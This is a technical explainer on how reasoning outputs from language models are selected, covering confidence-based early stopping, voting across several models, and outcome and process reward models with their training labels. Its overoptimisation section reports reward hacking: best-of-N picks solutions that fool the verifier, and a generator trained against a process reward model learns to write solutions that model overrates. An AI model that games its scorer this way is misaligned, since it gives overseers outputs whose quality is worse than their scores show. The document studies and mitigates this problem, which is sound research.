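DeepConf's savings in computing look more dependable than its gains in accuracy. It can stop a solution midway once its confidence falls below a threshold set from 16 complete solutions, and can stop sampling once the votes agree. On four mathematics competitions, the version that aims to keep the top 10% of solutions by confidence used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a plain vote over 512 samples. Its accuracy ranged from 0.9 points below the plain vote's to 7.8 points above it.

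### Agreement among separately trained models

If a generator is confident in a wrong answer, its own confidence can't correct the vote, but adding samples from another model may help if that model makes different mistakes. Suppose a second model answers the example problem with 35 half of the time, 42 a third of the time and 28 otherwise. A vote among samples from either model alone would pick a wrong answer. If half of the samples come from each model, the right answer, 42, wins with 33% of the vote, against 25% each for 36 and 35. If the second model's most common answer were also 36, then 36 would still win.

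Komiyama and colleagues found that, with unlimited votes on AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B alone would score 90.0% and the weaker Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 73.0%, but a weighted mixture of the two would score 93.3%. The mixture's gain over GPT-OSS-20B is one problem out of 30, and finding the best weights requires problems with known answers.

Liu studies the simpler form of cross-model consensus, where several models each answer once and the most common answer wins. The worst case for any vote is a unanimous wrong answer, because there is no disagreement to reveal the error. Liu estimates how often this happens from the models' average accuracy, a, the correlation between their errors, ρ, and the shared-mistake rate, s. The correlation is 0 if the models fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same problems. The shared-mistake rate is the probability that a failing model gives the one wrong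 answer that other failing models also tend to give.

The model assigns each problem its own probability of being solved, drawn from a beta distribution with mean a. A higher ρ spreads these probabilities out, so that more problems are either easy for every model or hard for every model. For M models, the probability of a unanimous wrong answer is

sᴹ × Πⱼ [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), with j running from 0 to M − 1 and k = 1/ρ − 1

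The product is the probability that all M models fail, and sᴹ is the probability that they then all give the popular wrong answer.

For four models with a = 0.7, ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.5, k is 1 and the product is 0.3/1 × 1.3/2 × 2.3/3 × 3.3/4, or about 0.123. Multiplying by 0.5⁴ gives about a 0.8% chance of a unanimous wrong answer. If the models failed independently, all four would fail with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.0081, and the chance of a unanimous wrong answer would be about 0.05%. The correlation makes that outcome about 15 times as likely.

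Liu measured an average error correlation across five benchmarks of 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 across Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. In the worked example, lowering the correlation ρ from 0.68 to 0.47 reduces the unanimous-error rate only from 1.1% to 0.7%, while halving s reduces it by a factor of 16. Under this formula, having different models give different wrong answers when they fail together matters more than having them fail on different problems.

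The next table shows how often the four models agreed unanimously, and how often they were then wrong.

| Benchmark | Unanimous | Unanimous and wrong | Wrong share of unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 85% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| GSM8K | 94% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 53% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 13% | 3.0% | 23% |
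| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, ten options) | 48% | 14.3% | 30% |

Unanimous errors were close to zero on AIME and MATH-500 but not on OlympiadBench, so the low rate does not hold for all hard mathematics. The 3% on GPQA looks low mainly because the models rarely agreed there, and six of their 26 unanimous answers were wrong. On MMLU-Pro, the formula predicts 41%, far above the measured 14.3%, because models that answer wrongly split among several popular wrong options. A version of the formula that accounts for this split predicts 15.5%.

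The GPQA and MMLU-Pro rates may be too high. Two of the six GPQA errors were correct answers that the grader failed to match, and in another the models gave an energy per mole where the answer key had the same quantity per gram. The panel's accuracy on GPQA was 36.9%, while Fu and colleagues measured 68.9% for single attempts by the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Liu describes grading by option letter, but the inspected answers are numbers and phrases, so the grader may have rejected many more correct answers.

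On AIME 2024, the panel of four models scored 70.0% with one answer each, while 32 samples of Qwen3-235B scored 43.3%. Much of this gap reflects the choice of Qwen, since 12 samples of DeepSeek-V3.2 alone scored 63.3%. On AIME 2025, 12 DeepSeek samples scored 53.3%, ten points above the panel. A fairer comparison set panels of different models against the same number of samples from one model, averaged over the four models. In that comparison, mixing models raised scores by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but changed them by only −0.8 to 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

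A panel can also be less accurate than its best member when the models differ in strength. This may be why Wang, Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that combining several models did much worse than sampling one model repeatedly. Their models' single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 4.1% to 60.1%. But someone without labelled problems may not know which model is strongest, and a panel avoids having to choose.

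Separately trained models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. That figure isn't directly comparable with Liu's, because some forecasting errors come from events that no model could have foreseen.

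Voting among a large panel of models failed most clearly on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If s were 0.87 in the worked example, the unanimous-error rate would be about 7% instead of 0.8%.

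## How does an outcome reward model score a whole solution?

A majority vote returns the most common answer, even when a rarer one is right. An outcome reward model (ORM) reads each solution separately and gives it a score, so it can select an answer that appears only once. Suppose an ORM scores the six example solutions as follows:

| Solution | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
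| Answer | 36 | 36 | 36 | 42 | 42 | 49 |
| Score | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Best-of-N returns D, which has the right answer, 42, even though 36 has more votes. D scores only slightly higher than A, and without D in the pool, the system would return A, which is wrong.

### Training on final answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, published an early recipe for training an ORM. They introduced GSM8K for this work and used models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The recipe requires problems with known answers, but nobody has to read the sampled solutions:

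1. Fine-tune a language model for two passes over the 7,500 training problems and their written solutions. This model is the generator.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem. Label a solution 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Train a second language model for one pass over these 750,000 solutions to predict the labels. This model is the verifier.

Training the generator for longer made its single attempts more accurate but its samples less varied. The share of problems with at least one correct solution among 100 samples peaked within the first few passes over the training data, so Cobbe and colleagues stopped after two.

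The usual loss for right-or-wrong labels is binary cross-entropy. For n solutions with labels yᵢ and scores sᵢ between 0 and 1, it is

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log sᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − sᵢ)]

If the six example solutions were training data, D would add −log 0.8, or 0.22, to the sum, and A would add −log 0.3, or 1.20. Training would therefore push hardest to lower A's high score. Cobbe and colleagues used the squared error, (sᵢ − yᵢ)², and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

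The verifier is almost the same network as the generator, but it has two extra parameters that rescale its output for one vocabulary entry reserved for scoring. Cobbe and colleagues also kept training the verifier to predict the text of solutions, which made its scores more useful.

At test time, the system used best-of-N with 100 solutions per problem. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems, and Cobbe and colleagues think this is because it memorised the right answers before it learned to recognise sound reasoning. A large generator with a small verifier also beat a small generator with a large verifier, which they suggest is because the verifiers often relied on coarse cues instead of checking solutions thoroughly.

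*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) later reported results for open-weight models. Llama2-7B solved 38.6% of GSM8K problems with one attempt, 65.5% when an ORM chose among 20 solutions and 71.9% when it chose among 100. Mistral-7B solved 58.4%, 81.8% and 84.7% under the same conditions. Current models solve nearly all of these problems in one attempt, so the results are now useful mainly as evidence about the method.

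In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter system rose as the number of sampled solutions per problem increased to 400, then fell as it increased further.

### Scoring after every token

An outcome reward model can produce one score at the end of a solution or a new score after every token. To train the token-level version, every token is given the same label, which is whether the final answer is correct. Cobbe and colleagues found that the token-level verifier learned more slowly than the single-score verifier but ended up more accurate. The single-score verifier soon overfitted, although dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, brought it to a similar accuracy.

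Copying the final label to every token trains the model to score a partial solution by the share of its continuations that ended correctly. A correct first step gets a label of 0 whenever a later step fails, but the same opening can also occur in solutions that succeed. Suppose an opening occurs in four training solutions, three of which reach the right answer. The squared error for its score s is 3(s − 1)² + s², which is smallest at s = 0.75. Cross-entropy has its minimum at the same point.

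Yu and colleagues prove this in general for the squared error. A model trained this way estimates the probability that the generator will reach the right answer from a partial solution. Reinforcement learning researchers call such an estimate a value, so Yu and colleagues call the model an outcome-supervised value model. It is trained the same way as a token-level ORM, and the new name reflects its use on unfinished solutions.

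The proof assumes that the network fits its training data as well as possible. Long openings rarely recur word for word, so in practice the estimate depends on how well the network generalises from similar ones. It also depends on which model generated the training solutions, because a stronger model might correctly finish an opening that a weaker one cannot.

A partial solution can get a low value without containing a mistake. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 6, 1 and 1, the step 4 + 6 = 10 is correct, but 10, 1 and 1 can't make 24. Yu and colleagues compared labels for whether a step was correct with labels for whether it was correct and also helped to reach the answer. The two labels agreed 98.6% of the time on GSM8K but only 56.9% in the Game of 24.

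### Scores learned from preferences

Many tasks, such as giving advice or writing a summary, have no answer key. Developers instead ask people which of two responses is better and train a reward model on their choices. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers response y⁺ to y⁻ depends on the difference between their scores. The loss for one comparison is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

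where x is the prompt and r is the score. A difference of 2 means that people should choose the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time.

If the model adds 5 to the score of every response to a prompt, the differences between scores stay the same, and so does the loss. The comparisons therefore fix the scores only up to a constant, which can vary from prompt to prompt. Best-of-N still works, because it only compares responses to the same prompt. But the highest-scoring response might be excellent or just the least bad of several useless ones. An ORM trained on right and wrong answers instead estimates the probability that a solution is correct, so each score can be interpreted without comparing it to others.

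More comparisons of the same kind don't solve this problem. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study comparisons between the best of N sampled responses and another response drawn independently. With unlimited data, the learned score is

r(x, y) = log[P_best(y | x) / P_base(y | x)] + c(x)

where P_base is the probability that the generator writes y, P_best is the probability that y is the best of N, and c(x) is the unknown constant. If each individual response is rare, the logarithm is approximately (N − 1) log F plus a constant, where F is the share of the generator's responses that are no better than y. The score thus reflects a response's rank among the generator's other attempts at the same prompt. A response that beats 90% of them gets the same score, apart from c(x), whether the others are good or useless.

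Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting annotators reject all the responses. They call this the outside option and fix its score at zero. If an annotator chooses response i from J responses, the loss is

L = −R(x, yᵢ) + log(1 + Σⱼ exp R(x, yⱼ))

The 1 is exp(0), the term for the outside option of rejecting everything. A response's score now equals the log-odds that an annotator chooses it over the outside option. A positive score means acceptance is more likely than rejection, so zero is a natural threshold.

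This threshold alone did not reject every unacceptable text in their experiment. A 270-million-parameter model continued movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier, used in place of the annotators, labeled positive texts as acceptable. As N rose from 1 to 32, the number of unacceptable texts that best-of-N returned with a positive score rose from 104 to 210. With more samples, the reward model is more likely to give at least one unacceptable text a positive score.

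Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold with N. If 10% of samples on hard prompts score above zero, the best of 32 samples will score above zero 97% of the time. To bring this back to 10%, the system needs a threshold that only 0.33% of single samples exceed. In the experiment, the threshold rose from 0.26 for 4 samples to 0.75 for 32.

The system drew at most 32 samples in two batches of 16 and stopped after the first batch if its best text passed. This reduced the number of unacceptable texts it accepted from 210 to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, the system sometimes has to return nothing. The experiment was also easy for the method, because the simulated annotators followed the choice model that the loss assumes.

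### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Solution E's two errors cancelled out, so as training data it would get the label 1, just like the sound solution D. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels were false positives of this kind.

Labeling solutions as correct when faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer does less harm if such solutions are rare, as they were in the GSM8K solutions that Brown and colleagues checked by hand. The verifier can also learn from the many solutions in which similar errors led to wrong answers. If solutions with a certain error reach the right answer 10% of the time, the loss is smallest when the verifier scores them all 0.1, including those that reach it by luck. Cobbe and colleagues show one solution with faulty reasoning and a right answer that their verifier scored low, although they picked that example by hand.

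The reply is weaker for questions with few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, a solution with worthless reasoning still reaches the right answer about half the time, so the best score the verifier can give it is about 0.5. The verifier needs far more data to learn which kinds of reasoning are sound. Labels for individual steps avoid this problem but cost more to produce.

The weakness also matters less to a user who only wants the number 42, because D and E serve that goal equally well and the training labels match it. The two solutions are not equally useful to someone who wants a derivation to build on.

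### When more samples make selection worse

Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall in accuracy beyond 400 samples to a growing risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier. Best-of-N selects the solution with the highest score, which may be high because the solution is good or because the verifier overrates it. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality overoptimisation or reward hacking.

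Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with GPT-3 models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model took the place of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, selected responses with the smaller models, and measured quality with the large one. Quality first rose with n, the number of samples, and then fell. The gain over a single sample followed the formula

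R = d(α − βd), with d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here d² is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection moves the returned responses from the generator's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000.

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is four times β, for example, the gain peaks at about 150 samples, falls to about two thirds of that peak at 60,000, and reaches zero at about 24 million. Selection with a poor scorer can therefore waste a lot of computation before it does worse than a single sample.

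Imperfect scores don't always cause a decline. If the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected quality of the selected response keeps rising with its score. When quality and noise have equal variance, each extra point of score raises expected quality by half a point. Gao and colleagues did see a decline, and they conclude that their reward models' errors did not fit these assumptions.

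For solutions that are either right or wrong, the outcome depends on the highest scores. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, consider a threshold that starts at the top of the score range and moves down. The ROC curve plots the share of right solutions above the threshold against the share of wrong ones. If T′(0) is the slope at the start of this curve and p is the probability that a sample is correct, then as N grows the accuracy of best-of-N on a problem tends to

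T′(0)p / [T′(0)p + 1 − p]

This is the share of correct solutions among those with the very highest scores. With p = 0.3, a slope of 20 gives 90%, the same ceiling as the filter with a 20-to-1 ratio of acceptance rates. A slope of 1 gives 30%, so selection gains nothing. A slope of 0.5 gives 18%, well below the 30% accuracy of a single random sample. Accuracy reaches 100% only if some correct solutions score higher than every wrong one.

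A test with few samples can't show how accurate selection will be with many, because early gains depend on how well the scorer recognises clearly bad solutions, while the limit depends on its rare mistakes among the highest-scored ones. Dorner and colleagues found that two verifiers had the same accuracy on one GSM8K question with few samples but very different accuracies with many. In a related bound for filters, Iyengar shows that false positives reduce the success rate by at most N times the false-positive rate, where N is the number of samples, so a rate of 0.1% lowers it by at most one percentage point with ten samples.

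Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show why a small average error gives little protection. Imagine that one sample in a thousand is a wrong solution that the scorer rates above everything else. This solution appears in 1% of pools of 10, in 63% of pools of 1,000 and in over 99% of pools of 5,000, and it wins every time it appears. Their bound on the shortfall from a good reference policy has the form, leaving out constants and logarithms,

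C/N + √(Nε²)

where ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the generator's samples and C is larger when the generator rarely produces good responses. More samples reduce the first term but increase the second. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss really does grow as the second term predicts. The N that balances the two terms is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), but a developer rarely knows C or ε for a particular prompt.

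### Limiting overoptimisation

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of samples, N, at the value where accuracy peaks on problems with known answers. Another is to take a vote among several high-scoring solutions, so that a single overrated one cannot decide the result. Cobbe and colleagues found that voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 solutions with 100 samples, and among about the top 30 with 3,200.

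Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which makes high-scoring solutions more likely to be returned but limits how much more likely. It gives a solution with score r the weight

w = max(0, (r − λ)/β)

The developer sets β, and the system chooses λ so that the average weight in the pool is 1. In the example, β = 0.1 gives λ = 0.5. D gets a weight of 3, A gets 2, E gets 1 and the others get 0. The system then draws solutions at random and accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, so it returns D half the time, A a third of the time and E a sixth of the time.

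This does worse than best-of-N on the example, because it returns the wrong answer, 36, a third of the time. Its advantage is that no weight can exceed 5, given scores of at most 1 and these values of β and λ. It would therefore return the overrated solution that the generator writes once in a thousand samples at most 0.5% of the time, however large N becomes. A smaller β raises this limit and brings the method closer to best-of-N.

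Huang and colleagues compared the two methods with up to 8,192 samples from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to Phi-3-Mini without selection, for four reward models of increasing size.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
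| GEMMA-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

On these two benchmarks, best-of-N did worse than no selection only on GSM8K with the weakest reward model. Best-of-N and the new method performed similarly in most other cases, and many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the new method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Using a better reward model made more difference than using its scores more cautiously.

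More training data also allows a system to use more samples, although the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses whose true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that no method of selection can gain more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence, which is roughly log N − 1 for best-of-N. M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes about log(pM), further samples add risk but little potential gain. The useful number of samples therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

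Tests of the theory used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. Models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its preferences, and each was tested at values of N up to 8,192 to find where best-of-N gave the highest true quality. The gain at that peak rose in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons used in training. This relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the preferences contained no noise, though log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest model. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

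## How does a process reward model score intermediate steps?

A process reward model (PRM) gives each intermediate step its own score. Solution E reaches the right answer because its two errors cancel out, so an ORM learns from it as if it were sound. Suppose E has four steps, with the errors in the second and third. An accurate PRM scores the first step high and the second low, so a reader can see where the solution went wrong.

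A program first splits the solution into steps, usually at line breaks. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) trained their generator to write one step per line so that solutions could be split this way. The process reward model then reads the whole solution once and outputs a score at the end of each step. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025), each training label is therefore on the last token of its step, whereas the outcome reward model used for comparison has the final label on every token. Line breaks only reflect layout, so a step can be anything from a single subtraction to half of the solution.

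The usual loss is the binary cross-entropy of an ORM, added up over the K steps of a solution:

L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log sᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − sᵢ)], with i running from 1 to K

Here yᵢ is the label of step i and sᵢ is its score. Training can therefore raise the score of E's correct first step while lowering the score of its incorrect second step.

### Correct so far, or likely to succeed

A step's score can be either the probability that the reasoning is correct up to that point or the probability that the generator will reach the right answer from there, which is the value described earlier.

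A step's value can be low even when the step is correct, or high when it is wrong. In the earlier Game of 24 example, the step 4 + 6 = 10 is correct but leaves no way to make 24, so its value is zero. A generator may also make an error that it usually corrects a line later, in which case the value of the wrong step may still be 0.8.

Instructions to human annotators often mix the two meanings. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to mark the first "major mistake", which could be a false statement or a step that someone would have to undo before reaching the solution. Under the second criterion, 4 + 6 = 10 is a major mistake. Lightman and colleagues instead let annotators label a step neutral if it was valid but a poor suggestion.

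*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that earlier work never formally defined a correct step, and proposes two axioms: if every step is correct, the final answer is right, and if any step is incorrect, the final answer is wrong. It follows that a step is correct exactly when at least one solution with the right answer contains it. A correct step therefore leaves the right answer possible, and value measures how likely that answer is. Solution E breaks the second axiom because it reaches the right answer despite an incorrect step.

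### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of reward model, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter generator. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the generator's solution, and marked the first major mistake. Every step before the mistake was labeled 1, and that step and all later ones were labeled 0. After removing about 20% of the data, mostly because annotators disagreed too often, the team had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

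The system drew 96 samples per problem and took a weighted vote, adding up the scores of all solutions that shared an answer. It then returned the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer. To measure reasoning errors, annotators checked 200 of each system's solutions that had right answers and counted those with at least one wrong step.

| Selection method | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
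|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Weighted vote with an ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Weighted vote with a PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models greatly reduced both kinds of error, but the difference between them is too small to interpret. The ORM's 4.4% error rate would be 0.6% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 8.3% if one was enough. The PRM's rate would be 0.5% or 6.5% under the same rules. The two models were also similar because the PRM started from the ORM's weights and the team then trained it on relatively few step labels.

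The ORM's success at avoiding faulty reasoning is more surprising, since its training labels didn't mark which steps were wrong. Averaged over all steps, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its training labels only 77% of the time. This could be partly because early steps of a failed solution are often correct, but Uesato and colleagues found a similar pattern at the final step alone. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the network than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

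Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger generator, harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The annotators stopped at the first incorrect step of each solution. To get the most from their labels, the team mainly showed them solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, because the PRM must have scored at least one step incorrectly.

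The training data included 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems, and the team tested on the other 500, which later papers call MATH-500. With 1,860 samples per problem from a model based on GPT-4, best-of-N solved 78.2% of the problems with the PRM and 72.4% with the ORM, and majority voting solved 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of samples.

This comparison was not controlled, because the ORM was trained on about ten times as much data, drawn at random, while the PRM was trained on solutions chosen to expose its mistakes. In a second experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained much smaller reward models on identical solutions and used the large PRM in place of human annotators. One model learned from step labels, another from the large PRM's label for each whole solution, and a third from final answers. The model trained on step labels selected solutions best at every amount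 of data. Whole-solution labels also worked noticeably better than final answers, so part of the ordinary ORM's disadvantage came from solutions like E.

The team also tested the large models on recent exams that the generator was unlikely to have seen, with 100 samples per problem. These included AP exams, which are American exams at first-year college level, and the AMC, a school mathematics competition.

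| Exam | Problems | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |

The PRM did best on all four tests. The ORM did worse than majority voting on every AP exam and beat it overall only because of its AMC result.

Step labels helped a lot here, though they had made little difference on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues changed the generator, the problems and the amount of feedback all at once, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. The number of steps is one plausible factor, because GSM8K solutions are short and a step label therefore adds less information beyond the final answer.

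### Labels from rollouts

Human step labels are expensive, especially for advanced mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with rollouts, which are completions sampled from a partial solution. A language model called the completer generates several rollouts from each step, and a program checks their final answers. The step's hard label is 1 if any rollout is right, and its soft label is the fraction that are right. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25.

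These labels measure value, so they depend on the completer as well as the step. A weak completer may fail from a good step, and a strong one may recover from a bad one. Hard labels also become more lenient as the number of rollouts grows. If each rollout from a wrong step has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34% with four rollouts and 57% with eight.

Wang, Li and colleagues saw this effect when they compared rollout labels with their own labels for 160 GSM8K steps. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts and less accurate with more. Soft labels kept getting closer to human judgement as rollouts increased. Verifiers trained on either kind performed about equally well. The completer did noticeably worse when its training data excluded the questions being labelled, so 86% may be optimistic for new problems.

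With 256 samples per problem and three generators of 34 to 70 billion parameters, the resulting PRM beat an ORM by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 on MATH-500. It also did better on MATH than a PRM trained on PRM800K. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to their training data, which was four times as large and came from solutions more like those of their generators.

One of their examples shows the strength and the weakness of rollout labels. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven, and the task is to find the thirteenth term. The ORM gave a wrong solution a higher score (0.84) than one with the right answer, −18 (0.73). The PRM ranked them correctly. It gave the wrong solution 0.53 at the step where it went wrong and 0.38 at later steps, while every score shown for the other solution was at least 0.85. But that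 solution also contains a mistake, because it gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, where d is the difference between terms, instead of 108 + 15d. The error cancels out if the same expression appears in the sum of seven terms. A score of 0.85 is therefore reasonable for that step as an estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer, but not as a judgement of whether the step is correct.

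The PRM also became less useful when the generator changed. Wang, Li and colleagues used it as a reward to train a 7-billion-parameter generator further. On MATH-500, choosing solutions with the PRM was more accurate than majority voting before this training (37.3% against 35.1%) but less accurate afterwards (41.1% against 42.3%). They conclude that the PRM was no longer good enough for the improved generator. Training against the PRM's scores may also have taught the generator to write solutions that the PRM overrates.

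Rollouts also take a lot of compute. Running eight from each of ten steps means generating 80 endings for one solution. OmegaPRM, the method in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), needs fewer rollouts because it uses a binary search. It runs rollouts from the middle of a wrong solution. If any succeed, it looks for the first error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. For a solution with 16 steps, this takes about four rounds of rollouts instead of 16.

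A rollout estimate can also measure how much a step changes the chance of success. Amrith Setlur and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name process advantage verifiers. A step that lowers the chance from 0.75 to 0.50 scores −0.25. A step that restates an easy problem scores zero, even though the chance of success after it may be high. Setlur and colleagues estimate the change with a second model, called the prover. The prover should not be so strong that it recovers from any mistake, or so weak that it always fails, because every step would then score close to zero.

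These changes add little when ranking finished solutions, because ranking by their sum gives the same order as ranking by the last value. The sum equals the value after the last step minus the value before the first, and the starting value is the same for every solution to a problem. Scoring changes matters more when a system has to choose the next step of an unfinished solution.

### Labels from final answers alone

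Some methods avoid both annotators and rollouts. An implicit PRM, which Lifan Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, consists of two copies of a language model. One stays fixed as a reference, and the other learns from whole solutions labelled right or wrong. The score of step t is

rₜ = β log[π(step t) / π_ref(step t)]

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and the fixed model assign to the step, given everything before it, and β is a constant. The step scores add up to the score of the whole solution, so training on solutions produces step scores at no extra cost.

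Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that summing over steps gives every step the same share of the credit or blame, whichever step caused the error. They treat a solution as wrong if and only if at least one of its steps is wrong. Their process reward model estimates the probability pₜ that the first t steps of a solution contain an error.

The obvious way to train this PRM is to use the highest pₜ as the prediction for the whole solution and compare it with the outcome label. When Jia and colleagues tried this, the PRM soon produced useful scores only at the last step, which made it an ORM. The last "opening" is the complete solution, so the network could predict the label from it and ignore the rest. They therefore use a weighted average that leans towards the highest values:

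P = Σₜ wₜpₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Suppose the three openings of a solution have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Their average is 0.4 and their maximum is 0.9. The formula gives 0.54 with α = 1 and 0.87 with α = 0.2. Every step keeps some weight, so training also adjusts the early scores. Jia and colleagues call the method learnable credit assignment. They prove that with a small enough α, the PRM that labels every opening correctly has the lowest loss. The proof assumes that correct openings don't occur almost exclusively in wrong solutions. It also relies on the weakest-link rule, which solution E violates.

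The rule has another limit, because a solution can make a mistake and then fix it. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow for this by predicting two probabilities at each step. The break probability bₜ is the chance that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and the repair probability rₜ is the chance that it resolves an existing error. If gₜ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

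gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)rₜ, with g₀ = 1

Suppose a solution goes wrong in its second step and corrects itself in the third. If the break probabilities for the three steps are 0.05, 0.8 and 0.1, and the repair probabilities for the second and third steps are 0.1 and 0.7, the scores are 0.95, 0.20 and 0.74. Each score depends on the previous one, so training the last score against an outcome label also trains the predictions for earlier steps.

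For this method, Gan and colleagues used human step labels from 20% of PRM800K and added three outcome-labelled solutions for each step-labelled one. A language model had filtered the outcome-labelled solutions to remove those whose reasoning did not match their answer.

### From step scores to one score

Best-of-N needs one number per solution, so the system has to combine the step scores. The rule it uses can change the winner. Compare a solution with ten steps, each scored 0.95, with one that has three steps, each scored 0.85:

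| Rule | Ten steps at 0.95 | Three steps at 0.85 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.85 | Ten steps |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.61 | Three steps |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.85 | Ten steps |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.85 | Ten steps |

Multiplying the step scores is the natural choice if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, because the product is then the probability that the whole solution is correct. A solution with ten steps that each carry a small risk of error can therefore score lower than one with three riskier steps. However, the product also depends on how the program divides the solution into steps. If it splits one step into two and each gets the original score, the product falls even though the reasoning is the same.

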